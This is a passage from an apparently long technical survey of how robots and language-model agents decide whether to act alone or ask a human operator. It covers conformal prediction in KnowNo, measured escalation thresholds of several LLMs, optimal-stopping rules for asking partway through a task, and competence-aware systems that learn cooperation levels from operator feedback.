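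A second approach is to train a separate failure predictor on past attempts labelled as successes or failures. It can use signals that the system never reports in words, such as how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next words. Some designers train the predictor and the rule for asking together, which researchers call learning to defer. The main difficulty is getting labels, because a robot's designer may have few recorded failures and not want to cause more. Extra signals may also add little. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, trained classifiers on five uncertainty signals from agents doing online research, and none predicted failure better than stated confidence alone.

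A robot can estimate its chance of completing a task by simulating it first. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir had a wheeled robot simulate its route ten times before setting off. The robot used the results to calculate its confidence that it would arrive within a time limit. That estimate becomes outdated if something blocks the path, but each new assessment took about 46 seconds to compute, which was too long to repeat continuously.

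The robot therefore ran a much faster check every second. Each check took about 0.003 seconds. It compared the robot's actual position with the positions that the simulation had predicted and calculated a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. An index near 0 means that the observed outcome was among the least likely in the prediction. When the index fell below a threshold, the robot repeated the full assessment. Raising the threshold made the robot reassess itself more often, which made its confidence more accurate but used more computing time.

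In ten live demonstrations, a cardboard box blocked the robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed its chances and reported "very bad confidence", so the operator drove it around the box and handed control back. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished alone. The operator was one of the researchers, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not that it would help an ordinary operator. The method also depends on the simulator, because a robot that drives exactly as predicted towards a hazard missing from its model will detect nothing unexpected until it gets there.

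### Asking when more than one option stays plausible

Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose a confidence cut-off that limits errors even if the system's confidence is inaccurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to robots that plan with a language model. The models used in its method, KnowNo, are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still builds on the idea.

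Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each, and KnowNo keeps every option whose probability exceeds a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to the operator and asks which to choose.

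The cut-off comes from a calibration set, in this case 400 scenarios that people had labelled with the correct option. For each scenario, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. If the designer wants the robot to keep the correct option in at least 85 per cent of new scenarios, the basic method takes the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It would keep both a plastic bowl at 0.55 and a metal bowl at 0.35, so it would ask.

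If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401, so the chance that it is among the lowest 341 is 341/401, just over 85 per cent. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. In practice, Ren and colleagues made the cut-off slightly stricter, to be 99 per cent sure of reaching the target with the particular calibration set they had drawn.

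The guarantee covers the share of tasks completed across many scenarios, with the operator's help. It depends on several assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set.
- The operator always picks the right option if it is there, which amounts to setting $h$ to zero.
- The text given to the language model describes the surroundings correctly.
- The robot can physically carry out the action it selects.

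Even when all of these hold, the guarantee doesn't supply the $p$ that the act-or-ask rule needs. Suppose the target is 85 per cent and the robot acts alone in half the scenarios. All the permitted failures could occur in that half, and the robot would then be wrong in 30 per cent of the cases where it didn't ask. The method also doesn't weigh how serious a failure is. A metal bowl in the microwave and a drink of the wrong flavour each count as one failure, unless the designer sets separate targets for them.

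In tests on a real robot arm that sorted toy food, Ren and colleagues aimed for a success rate of 75 per cent and achieved 74 per cent over 50 trials. Without help, the arm succeeded in 38 per cent. With their method, it asked for help at 58 per cent of steps, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that used the model's raw probabilities and planned about equally well. Even so, it asked at least once in 92 per cent of trials.

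With a worse language model, such a robot asks for help more often instead of failing more often. When the researchers replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters in multiple-choice questions, the planner still reached its target success rate of 85 per cent, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of scenarios instead of 67 per cent. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options pass the cut-off, which reduces the number of requests.

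The assumption about new scenarios is the hardest to check outside a laboratory. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates how much a similar guarantee can weaken when conditions change. This depends on how much the distribution of the robot's errors changes, not on how different the surroundings look. Starting farther from the obstacles may make little difference, but a change that causes a new kind of error can undermine the guarantee.

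### How willing language models are to ask

A system can have a good estimate of $p$ and still apply the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, separated the two problems in an experiment published in April 2026. They used five sets of recorded human decisions and outcomes, and turned each into a choice between two answers:

- whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking;
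- whether a lender would approve a loan;
- whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment as toxic;
- which of two films a person would rate more highly;
- whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident.

The researchers treated the accident dilemmas as a side check, because agents seldom face them. The models asked for help in 68 to 100 per cent of those cases, and information about their likely accuracy made little difference. The results below come from the other four tasks.

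The researchers tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. Each model first made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. In most runs, it also received a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 had obtained a loan. The researchers varied the accuracy of the hints to find each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

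If a model uses the accuracy given in the hint, its threshold implies how many times worse an error is than a question. With an operator who is never wrong, a threshold of 0.75 makes sense if an error is four times as bad as a question. The last column below gives this ratio for each model.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
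| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

A threshold over 100 per cent means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Neither size nor family predicts a model's threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than GPT-5-nano.

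None of these thresholds is wrong, since the models had no information about costs in these runs. The differences matter because each model has a default threshold that the person deploying it may not know. If a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions, its staff could suddenly receive far fewer questions and miss some they would have wanted.

The researchers then removed the hints and used how often each model escalated to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 per cent). Average self-estimates ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while average actual accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent. This measure is indirect and assumes that a model escalates for the same reasons with or without a hint.

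Averages hide some of the worst calibration errors. GPT-5-mini appeared well calibrated overall, estimating its accuracy at 80 per cent when it was actually 78. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some toxic comments. Confidence also did not predict how readily a model acted. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate but was among the models that acted on it least readily.

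DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, let them reason more before answering, or did both. The percentages show how often each model chose the option with the lower expected cost.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
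| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model predicted more accurately but also escalated less. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. Even with both changes, it made the costlier choice about one time in eight.

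Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in every test but one, including all those on films, a task it had not been trained on. Its one mistake came in a case where acting and asking had the same expected cost.

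That near-perfect score shows that a model can learn the act-or-ask rule when a hint supplies $p$. Without the hint, the fine-tuned model still did the arithmetic correctly and used the right threshold, but its estimate of $p$ was no better than before training. It made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 per cent. It chose correctly only about 84 per cent of the time on the two tasks tested. This fell to between 48 and 68 per cent when the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a question, because the right choice then depended on the exact value of $p$.

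The experiment also treats the operator's answers as always correct, because the recorded decision or outcome counts as the truth. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would lower the best threshold. The harm from errors and the burden of reviews are also rarely as fixed as they were here.

A model may fail to notice that it needs to ask for information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents request necessary information that has been withheld from them. Frontier models completed 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. A model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and got better results after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for asking about real gaps and penalised needless questions. These gains carried over to other kinds of task.

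### Asking partway through

The systems described so far finish reasoning before they decide whether to ask. A system might do better to stop earlier if the attempt is already clearly going badly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, from the branch of mathematics about when to stop gathering evidence and act. In the paper, a small language model passes its work to a stronger model instead of a human, but the mathematics would be the same for a human operator with known costs and a known error rate.

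Suppose that an attempt takes $T$ steps, each costing $c$. After step $t$, the system has an estimate $b_t$ of the probability that its finished answer will be right. A simple rule compares asking now with finishing the attempt alone. The system should ask if

$$b_t < 1 - h - \frac{L}{W} + \frac{(T-t)c}{W}.$$

At the last step, the final term disappears and the threshold is the same as for a single decision. The threshold is higher at earlier steps because asking also avoids the loss from the remaining steps.

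This rule ignores a third possibility, which is to continue for one more step and then decide again. An extra step is as likely to be discouraging as encouraging, in the sense that it leaves the estimate unchanged on average. Like a computation in metareasoning, it may still be worth its cost if it could change the decision. To include this possibility, let $V_t(b)$ be the lowest expected cost from step $t$ onwards when the estimate is $b$. Then

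$$V_t(b) = \min\{\,L + hW,\;\; c + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}(b_{t+1}) \mid b_t = b]\,\},$$

and at the end $V_T(b) = \min\{L + hW,\ (1-b)W\}$. A computer can solve this by starting at the last step and working backwards.

Shaikh proves that under the best policy, the system asks at each step if its estimate is at or below that step's threshold, and continues otherwise. A higher estimate now makes a high estimate later more likely, so the loss from continuing falls as the estimate rises. The loss from asking stays the same, so if continuing is better than asking at one estimate, it is also better at every higher estimate.

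The proof assumes that, once one knows whether the attempt will succeed, the evidence at each step is independent of the evidence at other steps. It also assumes that costs are fixed, that the helper's reliability doesn't depend on the case, and that the system never regains control after asking. The first assumption fails in real reasoning because one mistaken step tends to lead to another. The thresholds don't necessarily rise or fall steadily, and Shaikh withdrew an earlier claim that they always rise.

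In a simulation with 40 steps, the best threshold for giving up stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for nearly the whole attempt, then jumped to 0.75 at the end. Another step took so little computation that it made sense to wait for more evidence unless the attempt was almost certain to fail. The simple rule set its first threshold at 0.83, although the model started with only a 60 per cent chance of success, and it gave up on 62 per cent of questions after one step. It was less accurate than the best policy and used more computation.

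Errors in the estimate matter here for the same reason as at the kerb. Shaikh shows that when the system chooses between asking now and finishing alone, the avoidable loss is at most $W$ times the average error in the estimate. When 30 per cent of the failing attempts in the simulation produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent. The system also asked for help less often, in 37 per cent of cases instead of 47, even though it needed more help.

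Shaikh also tried the idea on 257 short programming tasks, with a small Qwen model that could hand its work to a larger one. The small model alone solved 62.3 per cent. When it handed over any task for which its estimated chance of success fell below 0.5, the pair solved 74.7 per cent. It handed over 37 per cent of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. The pair generated about as much text as the small model alone, because stopping attempts early saved as much text as the larger model added. Waiting until each attempt was complete required about 40 per cent more text for the same accuracy. These totals count both models' text equally, so the real saving depends on what each model costs to run.

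The experiment used only one pair of small models and one set of tasks. It also kept the same threshold at every step, so it did not test the optimal schedule. An average value of $h$ can mislead because tasks that are hard for the system may also be hard for its helper. In this experiment, the larger model failed on 19 per cent of all tasks but on 44 per cent of those that the small model had failed.

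Whether a system can usefully ask for help partway through a task depends on how early a failing attempt looks different from a successful one. Li and colleagues tested this with five open-weight models on long research tasks, recording each model's confidence at every step. At the end of the task, successful attempts had higher confidence than failed ones in 85 per cent of comparisons, but halfway through the figure was no more than 60 per cent, where chance would give 50. At the halfway point, the models reported 77 per cent confidence on average but succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts.

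This is probably because the agents kept changing direction. On one set of questions, they changed approach at least once in 87 per cent of attempts, so an agent's confidence in an early line of search was a poor guide to its final answer. Letting the agent finish, and restarting it if its final confidence was low, produced more correct answers than interrupting it midway, for a similar number of steps.

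On programming tasks, by contrast, where the agent ran commands and changed files, the halfway figure was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested, probably because early actions limited what the agent could do later. A research agent that waits until the end to ask has lost only time, but an agent that changes files may by then have done damage that the operator has to repair.

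## Planning a whole task across cooperation levels

A delivery robot makes many decisions on a trip, and each one affects the next. The route determines which crosswalks it meets, and an operator who takes the controls determines where it goes from there. A rule for a single decision leaves out these effects. The competence-aware system that Basich and colleagues introduced in 2020 plans the route and the cooperation levels together, and learns from experience how the operator responds. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer journal version, revises the model and tests it on simulated cars.

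### Three models in one plan

The system treats its task as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a task in which actions have uncertain results. The description lists the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the cost of each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, however the robot got there. A policy assigns an action to every state. If $C$ is the cost of an action and $T$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, the expected cost of finishing the task from state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is

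$$V^{\pi}(s) = C(s,\pi(s)) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V^{\pi}(s').$$

In words, this is the cost of the next action plus the average cost of finishing from wherever that action leads. The best policy has the lowest expected cost from the starting point. If a crossing costs 4.4 with the operator's help and the rest of the delivery costs 6, the direct route costs 10.4. A detour that costs 9 in total and needs no help is better, even if it is longer.

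A competence-aware system combines three models. The domain model describes the task as an ordinary route planner would, with the map, the robot's possible actions and their likely results. The autonomy model contains the cooperation levels, the autonomy profile and a penalty for using each level, such as the time lost while a car waits for a remote operator. The human feedback model describes how the operator is likely to respond, how much effort they make and how they drive. The system doesn't know the operator's responses or driving at first, so it estimates both from what it observes.

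The autonomy profile can contain several kinds of limit. The journal version gives examples for a car: the law may forbid it to drive itself in a school zone, snow may interfere with its sensors, and it may be wrong to hand control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are tentative. A car that cannot see the oncoming lane may at first need approval to edge out, and later get permission to do so alone. Basich and colleagues recommend a strict initial profile where failure would do serious harm, such as near pedestrians, and a looser one on a quiet highway. A profile that is too strict may rule out the best policy, while one with no limits gives the system more options to search and lets it try levels that nobody wants it to use.

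To plan with these models, the system expands the decision process so that each state includes the cooperation level the robot last used, and each action includes the level at which to carry it out. With four levels, there are four times as many states and actions, so up to sixteen times as many state-action combinations before the profile's restrictions are applied. The previous level matters because an operator who is already watching may respond differently from one who has just looked up. Recording it also lets the designer add a small penalty for each change of level, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth.

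The cooperation level determines what can happen next. In the table, $T(s')$ is the probability that the robot's own attempt leads to state $s'$, and $\tau(s')$ is the probability that the operator's driving leads there.

| Cooperation level | Probability that the next state is $s'$ |
|---|---|
| Operator drives | $\tau(s')$ |
| Approval | $P(\text{approve})\,T(s')$, plus $P(\text{refuse})$ if $s'$ is the present state |
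| Supervision | $P(\text{no override})\,T(s') + P(\text{override})\,\tau(s')$ |
| Alone | $T(s')$ |

The journal version changes this rule in two ways. An approved action now runs under supervision, which the 2020 version did not require. The operator may also override a robot that is acting alone, though this should be rare because nobody is required to watch the robot.

If approval were the only level and the operator refused every action, the robot would stay at the kerb for ever. Basich and colleagues therefore suggest including a level, such as manual control, that guarantees the task gets done, even if the cost is high.

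### One crosswalk, four levels

Suppose driving the robot across a road takes 10 units of the operator's effort. A request for approval takes 3 units, and there is a 0.2 chance that the operator refuses and then drives the robot across. Supervision takes 2 units, with a 0.3 chance of an override that takes another 8. If the robot crosses alone, the operator makes no effort, but there is a 0.08 chance of an accident with a loss of 100.

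| Cooperation level | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator drives | 10 | 10 |
| Approval | 3 + 0.2 × 10 | 5 |
| Supervision | 2 + 0.3 × 8 | 4.4 |
| Alone | 0.08 × 100 | 8 |

Supervision has the lowest cost unless the operator overrides the robot too often. If the chance of an override is $p$, the expected cost of supervision is $2 + 8p$, which exceeds the cost of approval once $p$ is above 0.375. The robot should therefore ask for approval first if the operator overrides four crossings in ten.

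These figures hold only if the operator's judgement removes the danger. If approved crossings were as risky as any others, each would carry an expected loss of 8, and the total for approval would be 11.4, more than for driving by hand. With these values, asking for approval makes sense only if the operator can usually tell a dangerous crossing from a safe one before it starts. Supervision similarly depends on the operator being able to take over in time, which the model assumes.

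The journal version's rule about approved actions could also change the comparison. If watching each approved crossing adds 2 to the operator's cost, the cost of approval rises from 5 to 6.6, and supervision has the lower cost as long as the chance of an override is below 0.575.

A refusal leaves the robot where it was and able to ask again, but an operator who has just said no will probably say no again. If the planner instead treated each answer as an independent draw with a 0.8 chance of approval, it would calculate an average total penalty of 3.75 for asking until the operator approved, which is lower than the penalty for letting the operator drive. The model can learn that a second refusal is likely because the state records that the robot has just used the approval level. The journal version's navigation experiment prevents immediate repeat requests by requiring the car to choose a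 different action after a refusal.

### Getting permission to try a new level

The robot cannot learn how an operator will respond to a cooperation level it never uses. Reinforcement learning programs usually solve this by trying unfamiliar actions at random, which would be dangerous on a road. Basich and colleagues instead use gated exploration, in which the robot must ask a human to add a forbidden level to its profile before trying it.

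The system chooses at random among its present level and the levels next to it, with better odds for those with lower expected cost. In the basic version, each level's weight is $e^{-q}$, where $q$ is its expected cost. At the crosswalk above, a robot currently under supervision would pick supervision again about 63 per cent of the time, approval 35 per cent and crossing alone 2 per cent. If the profile already allows the chosen level, nothing changes. Otherwise the system asks the human for permission, which applies only to that action in that kind of situation. A car might get permission to overtake unsupervised by day, in clear weather and light traffic, but still need supervision at night.

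Basich and colleagues prove that a system that starts with only levels the operator would accept will never use any other level, a property they call level-safety. Level-safety protects the operator's authority over the profile, but it does not guarantee physical safety, because an operator can accept a dangerous level. Who should have the power to widen the profile is a separate question of principle.

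They also prove a convergence theorem: given enough time, the system will use the best cooperation level in every situation. The proof first shows that the system's estimates of the operator's responses approach the true probabilities. Eventually, another response is no longer expected to change the choice of level. Exploration then stops, and the system uses the cheapest level it has found. The theorem depends on these conditions:

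- The operator gives nearly the same response whenever the same situation comes up.
- The operator's habits do not change over time.
- Every combination of situation and action keeps recurring.
- The operator would allow the best level, and also every level on the way to it from the initial profile.

The second condition is unrealistic for a new operator, who is still learning what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues answer that an operator's habits will eventually settle as long as the robot's abilities stay the same, and that early mistakes won't matter in the long run. By the same reasoning, a major software update could make much of the past feedback misleading. They suggest a training period in which the operator can watch the robot, and agreed criteria for when to approve or override.

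The third condition conflicts with the purpose of the system, since a robot that has found an efficient route stops visiting the other places. The fourth can fail even when the operator trusts the robot. An operator with no time to supervise might let the robot cross alone but refuse every request for supervision. A robot that starts at the approval level must pass through supervision before it can cross alone, so it would never learn that the operator would allow it to.

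The theorem also does not cover how long this takes, and it assumes that the domain model is accurate. If the robot badly underestimates the chance of an accident and the operator does not notice, the system can settle on the wrong cooperation level, for the same reason that an overconfident robot fails to ask.

### Competence belongs to the pair

In the worked example, 8 per cent of crossings would end in an accident if nobody intervened, but the operator overrides 30 per cent. At least 22 of every 30 overrides therefore stop a crossing that would have gone well. If the operator overrode only the dangerous crossings, the expected cost of supervision would fall from 4.4 to 2.64. If they overrode half of all crossings, it would rise to 6 and approval would become the best level. The robot's competence, defined as the level with the least expected cost, can therefore change with the operator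 even when the robot stays the same.

Basich and colleagues chose this definition partly to avoid setting an arbitrary threshold for competence, such as a minimum success rate. The disadvantage is that low competence doesn't show whether the robot drives badly and needs better software or the operator is too cautious and needs training.

Recent work on software agents usually separates ability from permission. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) measures autonomy by the complexity of the tasks an agent can reliably complete without human help, which leaves the operator out. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) assesses what an agent can do separately from what it may do. It rates an assistant for energy operations as a "Junior Operator" because the assistant writes and runs its own database queries but follows a set workflow when it assigns each query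 to a specialist program, so the rating describes only the machine. Permission is closer to the autonomy profile. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the level is a design decision, so a developer can make a capable agent stop regularly for feedback or let a weak one act alone on simple tasks. A competence-aware system makes a similar distinction, but it also learns which permitted level works best with a particular operator.

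### What happened in simulation

In 2020, Basich and colleagues tested the model on the campus delivery robot and on a car passing an obstacle, and averaged their results over 10 trials. The robot first repeated one delivery. The table gives the percentage of its actions at each cooperation level.

| Run | Operator drives | Approval | Supervision | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 45.8 | 0 | 41.7 |
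| 25th | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 12.5 |
| 100th | 18.2 | 0 | 0 | 81.8 |
| 150th | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 87.5 |

Supervision accounted for half of the actions by the 25th run and none by the 100th. It seems to have served as a step between asking for approval and acting alone, which fits an exploration method that moves one level at a time.

By the 150th run, after about 275 responses, the robot was using the best level in nearly all the states it could still reach, but in only about 90 per cent of states across the whole campus, because it had stopped visiting most places. When each delivery had a random start and destination, learning took longer but also prepared the robot for deliveries it had not yet made. It used the best level in about 95 per cent of all states by the 150th run and in nearly all of them by the 450th, after about 375 responses.

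The car learned to use the best level in almost 90 per cent of states from fewer than 60 responses, most of them given in the first 20 runs. By the end, it was passing the obstacle without supervision. The designers had deliberately limited how far it could generalise. If the operator let it edge out when an oncoming car was far away, it could apply that lesson on other single-lane roads, but not to oncoming cars at other distances.

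For the journal version, Basich and colleagues simulated a car driving around Amherst, Massachusetts. They varied the operator's consistency, or how often the operator follows a set rule instead of responding at random. The car reached the best level in every reachable state with every simulated operator, but it needed roughly twice as many responses when consistency was 0.8 as when it was 0.9 or 1. A fourth operator started at 0.6 and became more consistent with each trip. The car learned about as quickly from this operator as from those consistent from the start, which gives some support to the idea that early mistakes have no lasting effect.

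The car also learned to avoid the centre of town and the university, where pedestrians and blocked views would have required more help. On one fixed route, it needed fewer than 40 responses to significantly outperform a car that always drove under supervision and took no account of likely overrides. This is a weak baseline, since a designer who knew about the difficult junctions could have marked them on the map. The experiment does not show how much learning would add to such a design.

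Software simulated the operator in all of the journal version's experiments. It also granted permission in gated exploration, so no person judged whether a request was reasonable. The navigation experiment allowed unsupervised driving once the estimated chance of an override fell below 15 per cent, and the obstacle experiment used a threshold of 5 per cent.

The simulated operators' rules also made the problem easier. Once the car knew how the operator would respond, the best level in every situation was either full operator control or no operator involvement, so approval and supervision were useful only for learning. The simulations therefore show that the system can learn when to choose each of these two levels, but they do not test the case in the worked example, where supervision remains the best level.

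### Data from a prototype car

The journal version also reports data from a real prototype car. The car could drive under supervision or leave the driving to a human, and the researchers recorded when two safety drivers braked or accelerated while it was driving. They calculated how strongly each of 11 features in the car's model correlated with each of three kinds of override. They did not compare the car's performance with and without the competence-aware system, so the data are evidence about the drivers more than a test of the method.

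The features correlated differently with each driver's overrides. One feature's correlation with one kind of override was −0.17 for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. Another feature had a correlation of 0.29 with the first driver's overrides and almost none with the second's. A model of one driver would therefore predict the other badly, which supports the decision to learn each operator's habits separately.

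Basich and colleagues also conclude that the car's model lacked some of what the drivers were responding to, because no correlation was stronger than 0.4 in either direction. This is plausible, but the correlations give it little support. Two in their own table are stronger than 0.4 (−0.41 and −0.55, both for the second driver). Even if all of them were weak, that would not prove the model was missing something. If a driver brakes only when a pedestrian appears and something blocks the view, each feature alone may correlate weakly with braking even though the two together explain it completely.

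### When the operator's answers look random

The repair that Basich and colleagues proposed in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* for gaps in the robot's model, such as visibility at a crosswalk, uses feedback the robot already has. The robot's sensors may record many features that its planner ignores, because each added feature multiplies the number of states. The method decides which of them to add:

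1. The system looks for a situation in which it cannot predict any response with confidence, although it has seen the situation often enough to rule out bad luck. The campus experiment required 30 observations.
2. It checks which unused features correlate best with the operator's responses in that situation.
3. It trains a new model of the operator that includes the most promising feature.
4. It tests the new model on feedback that it held back from training, and keeps the feature only if the predictions improve by a set amount.

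In the campus experiment, the simulated operator's answers depended on a door's size and whether it opened by pushing or pulling. Colour was a decoy that matched size perfectly in one building. The operator also answered at random 5 per cent of the time. With random deliveries, the system added only the features that affected the answers and reached the best level in nearly all states, while the unmodified system hardly improved.

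When the robot repeated a single delivery, the method never discovered that visibility mattered at crosswalks, because the robot used only one crosswalk and the visibility there never changed. A robot that has worked on one route for months could have the same gap, and nobody would find it until the robot was sent elsewhere. The modification still helped with the doors. The unmodified system used the best level in less than 40 per cent of the states it visited, over 40 percentage points below the modified system, and needed more than 100 additional responses.

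In the journal version, Basich and colleagues gave simulated car passengers different temperaments. A "cautious" passenger took over at night in bad weather, a "conscientious" one took over if the car kept traffic waiting behind it, and a "rushed" one took over if the car hesitated too long. In the obstacle experiment, the modified system needed fewer than 50 responses to learn the right level for all or nearly all the states it visited. The unmodified system often learned to hand over all the driving because it could not tell good conditions from bad. It then received no more feedback, so a designer who only counted overrides might have thought it had finished learning.

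The repair works only for features that the robot can sense. If an operator stops the robot because of black ice that its sensors can't detect, searching the recorded data won't reveal the cause. The robot may still learn to leave such places to the operator, and Basich and colleagues consider it an advantage that the system can stay within a limit without identifying the reason for it.

The method also learns what the operator does, whether or not it is wise. The conscientious passenger overrides a car that is waiting safely, because of the drivers behind. Once the car's model includes the traffic behind it, the car predicts these overrides correctly and hands over control sooner. This counts as greater competence under the method's definition, even though it makes nobody safer.

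### When the operator changes

The original model also assumes a perfect human driver, so that switching to the human always restores safety. Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) object to this assumption in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*. Real operators get tired, and some are better than others. A system that ignores this will sometimes hand control to a person who is more likely to fail than the machine.

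The model gives each operator a hidden state, such as alert or tired, that the system has to infer from results. In one example, a drone must take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert operator succeeds with probability 0.9, a tired one with 0.3, and the drone alone with 0.6. If only the next photograph mattered, the operator should take it whenever the probability that they are alert is above 0.5.

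Suppose the system puts that chance at 0.7 and the operator's photograph is bad. An alert operator would fail 10 per cent of the time and a tired one 70 per cent, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the operator is alert becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1}{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.25 .$$

The drone should take the next photograph itself. The system doesn't need a camera pointed at the operator's face, because it judges the operator by the quality of the photographs. The weakness is that it can do this only after a mistake, which is acceptable for photographs but much less so for a road crossing.

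Over 2,000 simulated missions, the drone used less fuel on average with this method than with a model in which the operator always tires after a fixed number of tasks. The advantage was larger when the operator tired sooner than assumed, because the method could correct itself. Costen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the computer game Angry Birds, where the system chose who should take each shot. Inferring the operator's skill during the game helped when that skill was uncertain beforehand, but made little difference when it was already known. Both tests again used software in place of a human operator.

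In this model, either the human or the machine has full control at each step, with no levels in between. In *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023) accept the criticism of the original model and combine the two approaches. Their system keeps several cooperation levels and adds the operators' condition to the state, along with circumstances such as the weather, the time of day and the demand for help. It can then learn the best level for each operator in each condition and plan around who is likely to be available.

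In one of their examples, a robot can go to a destination worth 100 or to one worth 10. The route to the better destination crosses ice beside water that the robot must not enter. On each trip, either an expert or an apprentice is on duty, with equal probability. The expert can drive on ice, but the apprentice and the robot would probably slide into the water.

The original competence-aware system cannot distinguish the two operators. It learns that the operator succeeds on ice about half the time, which is too risky, so it always takes the safe route to the lesser destination. The contextual system takes the icy route when the expert is on duty and the safe route otherwise. Before the costs of travel and help, it earns 55 on average instead of 10. It also drives part of the way itself, whereas the method of Costen and colleagues has to bring in the expert sooner because it starts from the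 plan the robot would make alone, which would never head for the ice.

Mahmud and colleagues compared the methods on a version of the drone task in which the operator helps several drones and may be free, partly free or busy.

| Method | Reward from the task | Cost to the operator | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 262.5 | 240.8 | 21.7 |
| Costen and colleagues' method | 285.8 | 178.4 | 107.4 |
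| Original competence-aware system | 260.0 | 143.7 | 116.0 |
| Costen and colleagues' method, with operator costs added | 227.8 | 52.4 | 174.9 |
| Contextual system | 212.6 | 24.4 | 188.2 |

The contextual system has the highest total although it does the task worst. Compared with the original system, it gives up about 47 points of task reward to save about 119 points of the operator's effort. If that effort were worth less than 40 per cent of the value assumed here and both systems kept the same policies, the original would have the higher total. Much of the gap between Costen and colleagues' method and the contextual system also closes once their method accounts for the operator's effort. Their method could observe the operator's condition in this comparison, so the experiment did not test its main strength, inferring what it cannot observe.

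Those totals come from systems that were given the operator's habits in advance. When the systems had to learn those habits, the contextual system reached the best cooperation level in all states, while the original system did so in only 78 per cent. On a second task, a delivery vehicle could request help from a local operator or from a more distant one with an unreliable connection. The contextual system had the lowest average cost on all eight routes, by a margin of about 1 to 19 per cent over the original system, which requested help about twice as often.

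Mahmud and colleagues assume that the system can always observe an operator's condition. This is reasonable for conditions such as being busy or having a good connection, but less so for tiredness or skill. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy* (2023), a dissertation that brings this line of work together, extends the basic model to cases where the system cannot fully observe its own state. This is harder because a robot that is unsure where it was when the operator intervened cannot tell which situation the override concerned.

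The dissertation also considers operators who respond to what they expect the robot to do. For example, an operator may stop a robot on an empty pavement because it is heading for a busy junction. The original system would record the override as an objection to the pavement and might learn to ask for help there. The dissertation's extension allows for feedback about the robot's expected actions.

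### Several robots and one uncertain operator

In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) study one operator who helps several robots and whose skill is unknown. A single plan for the whole team soon becomes impractical as robots are added, because the number of joint states grows exponentially. In one of their tests, each decision took about ten and a half minutes to compute for two robots and over three hours for three.

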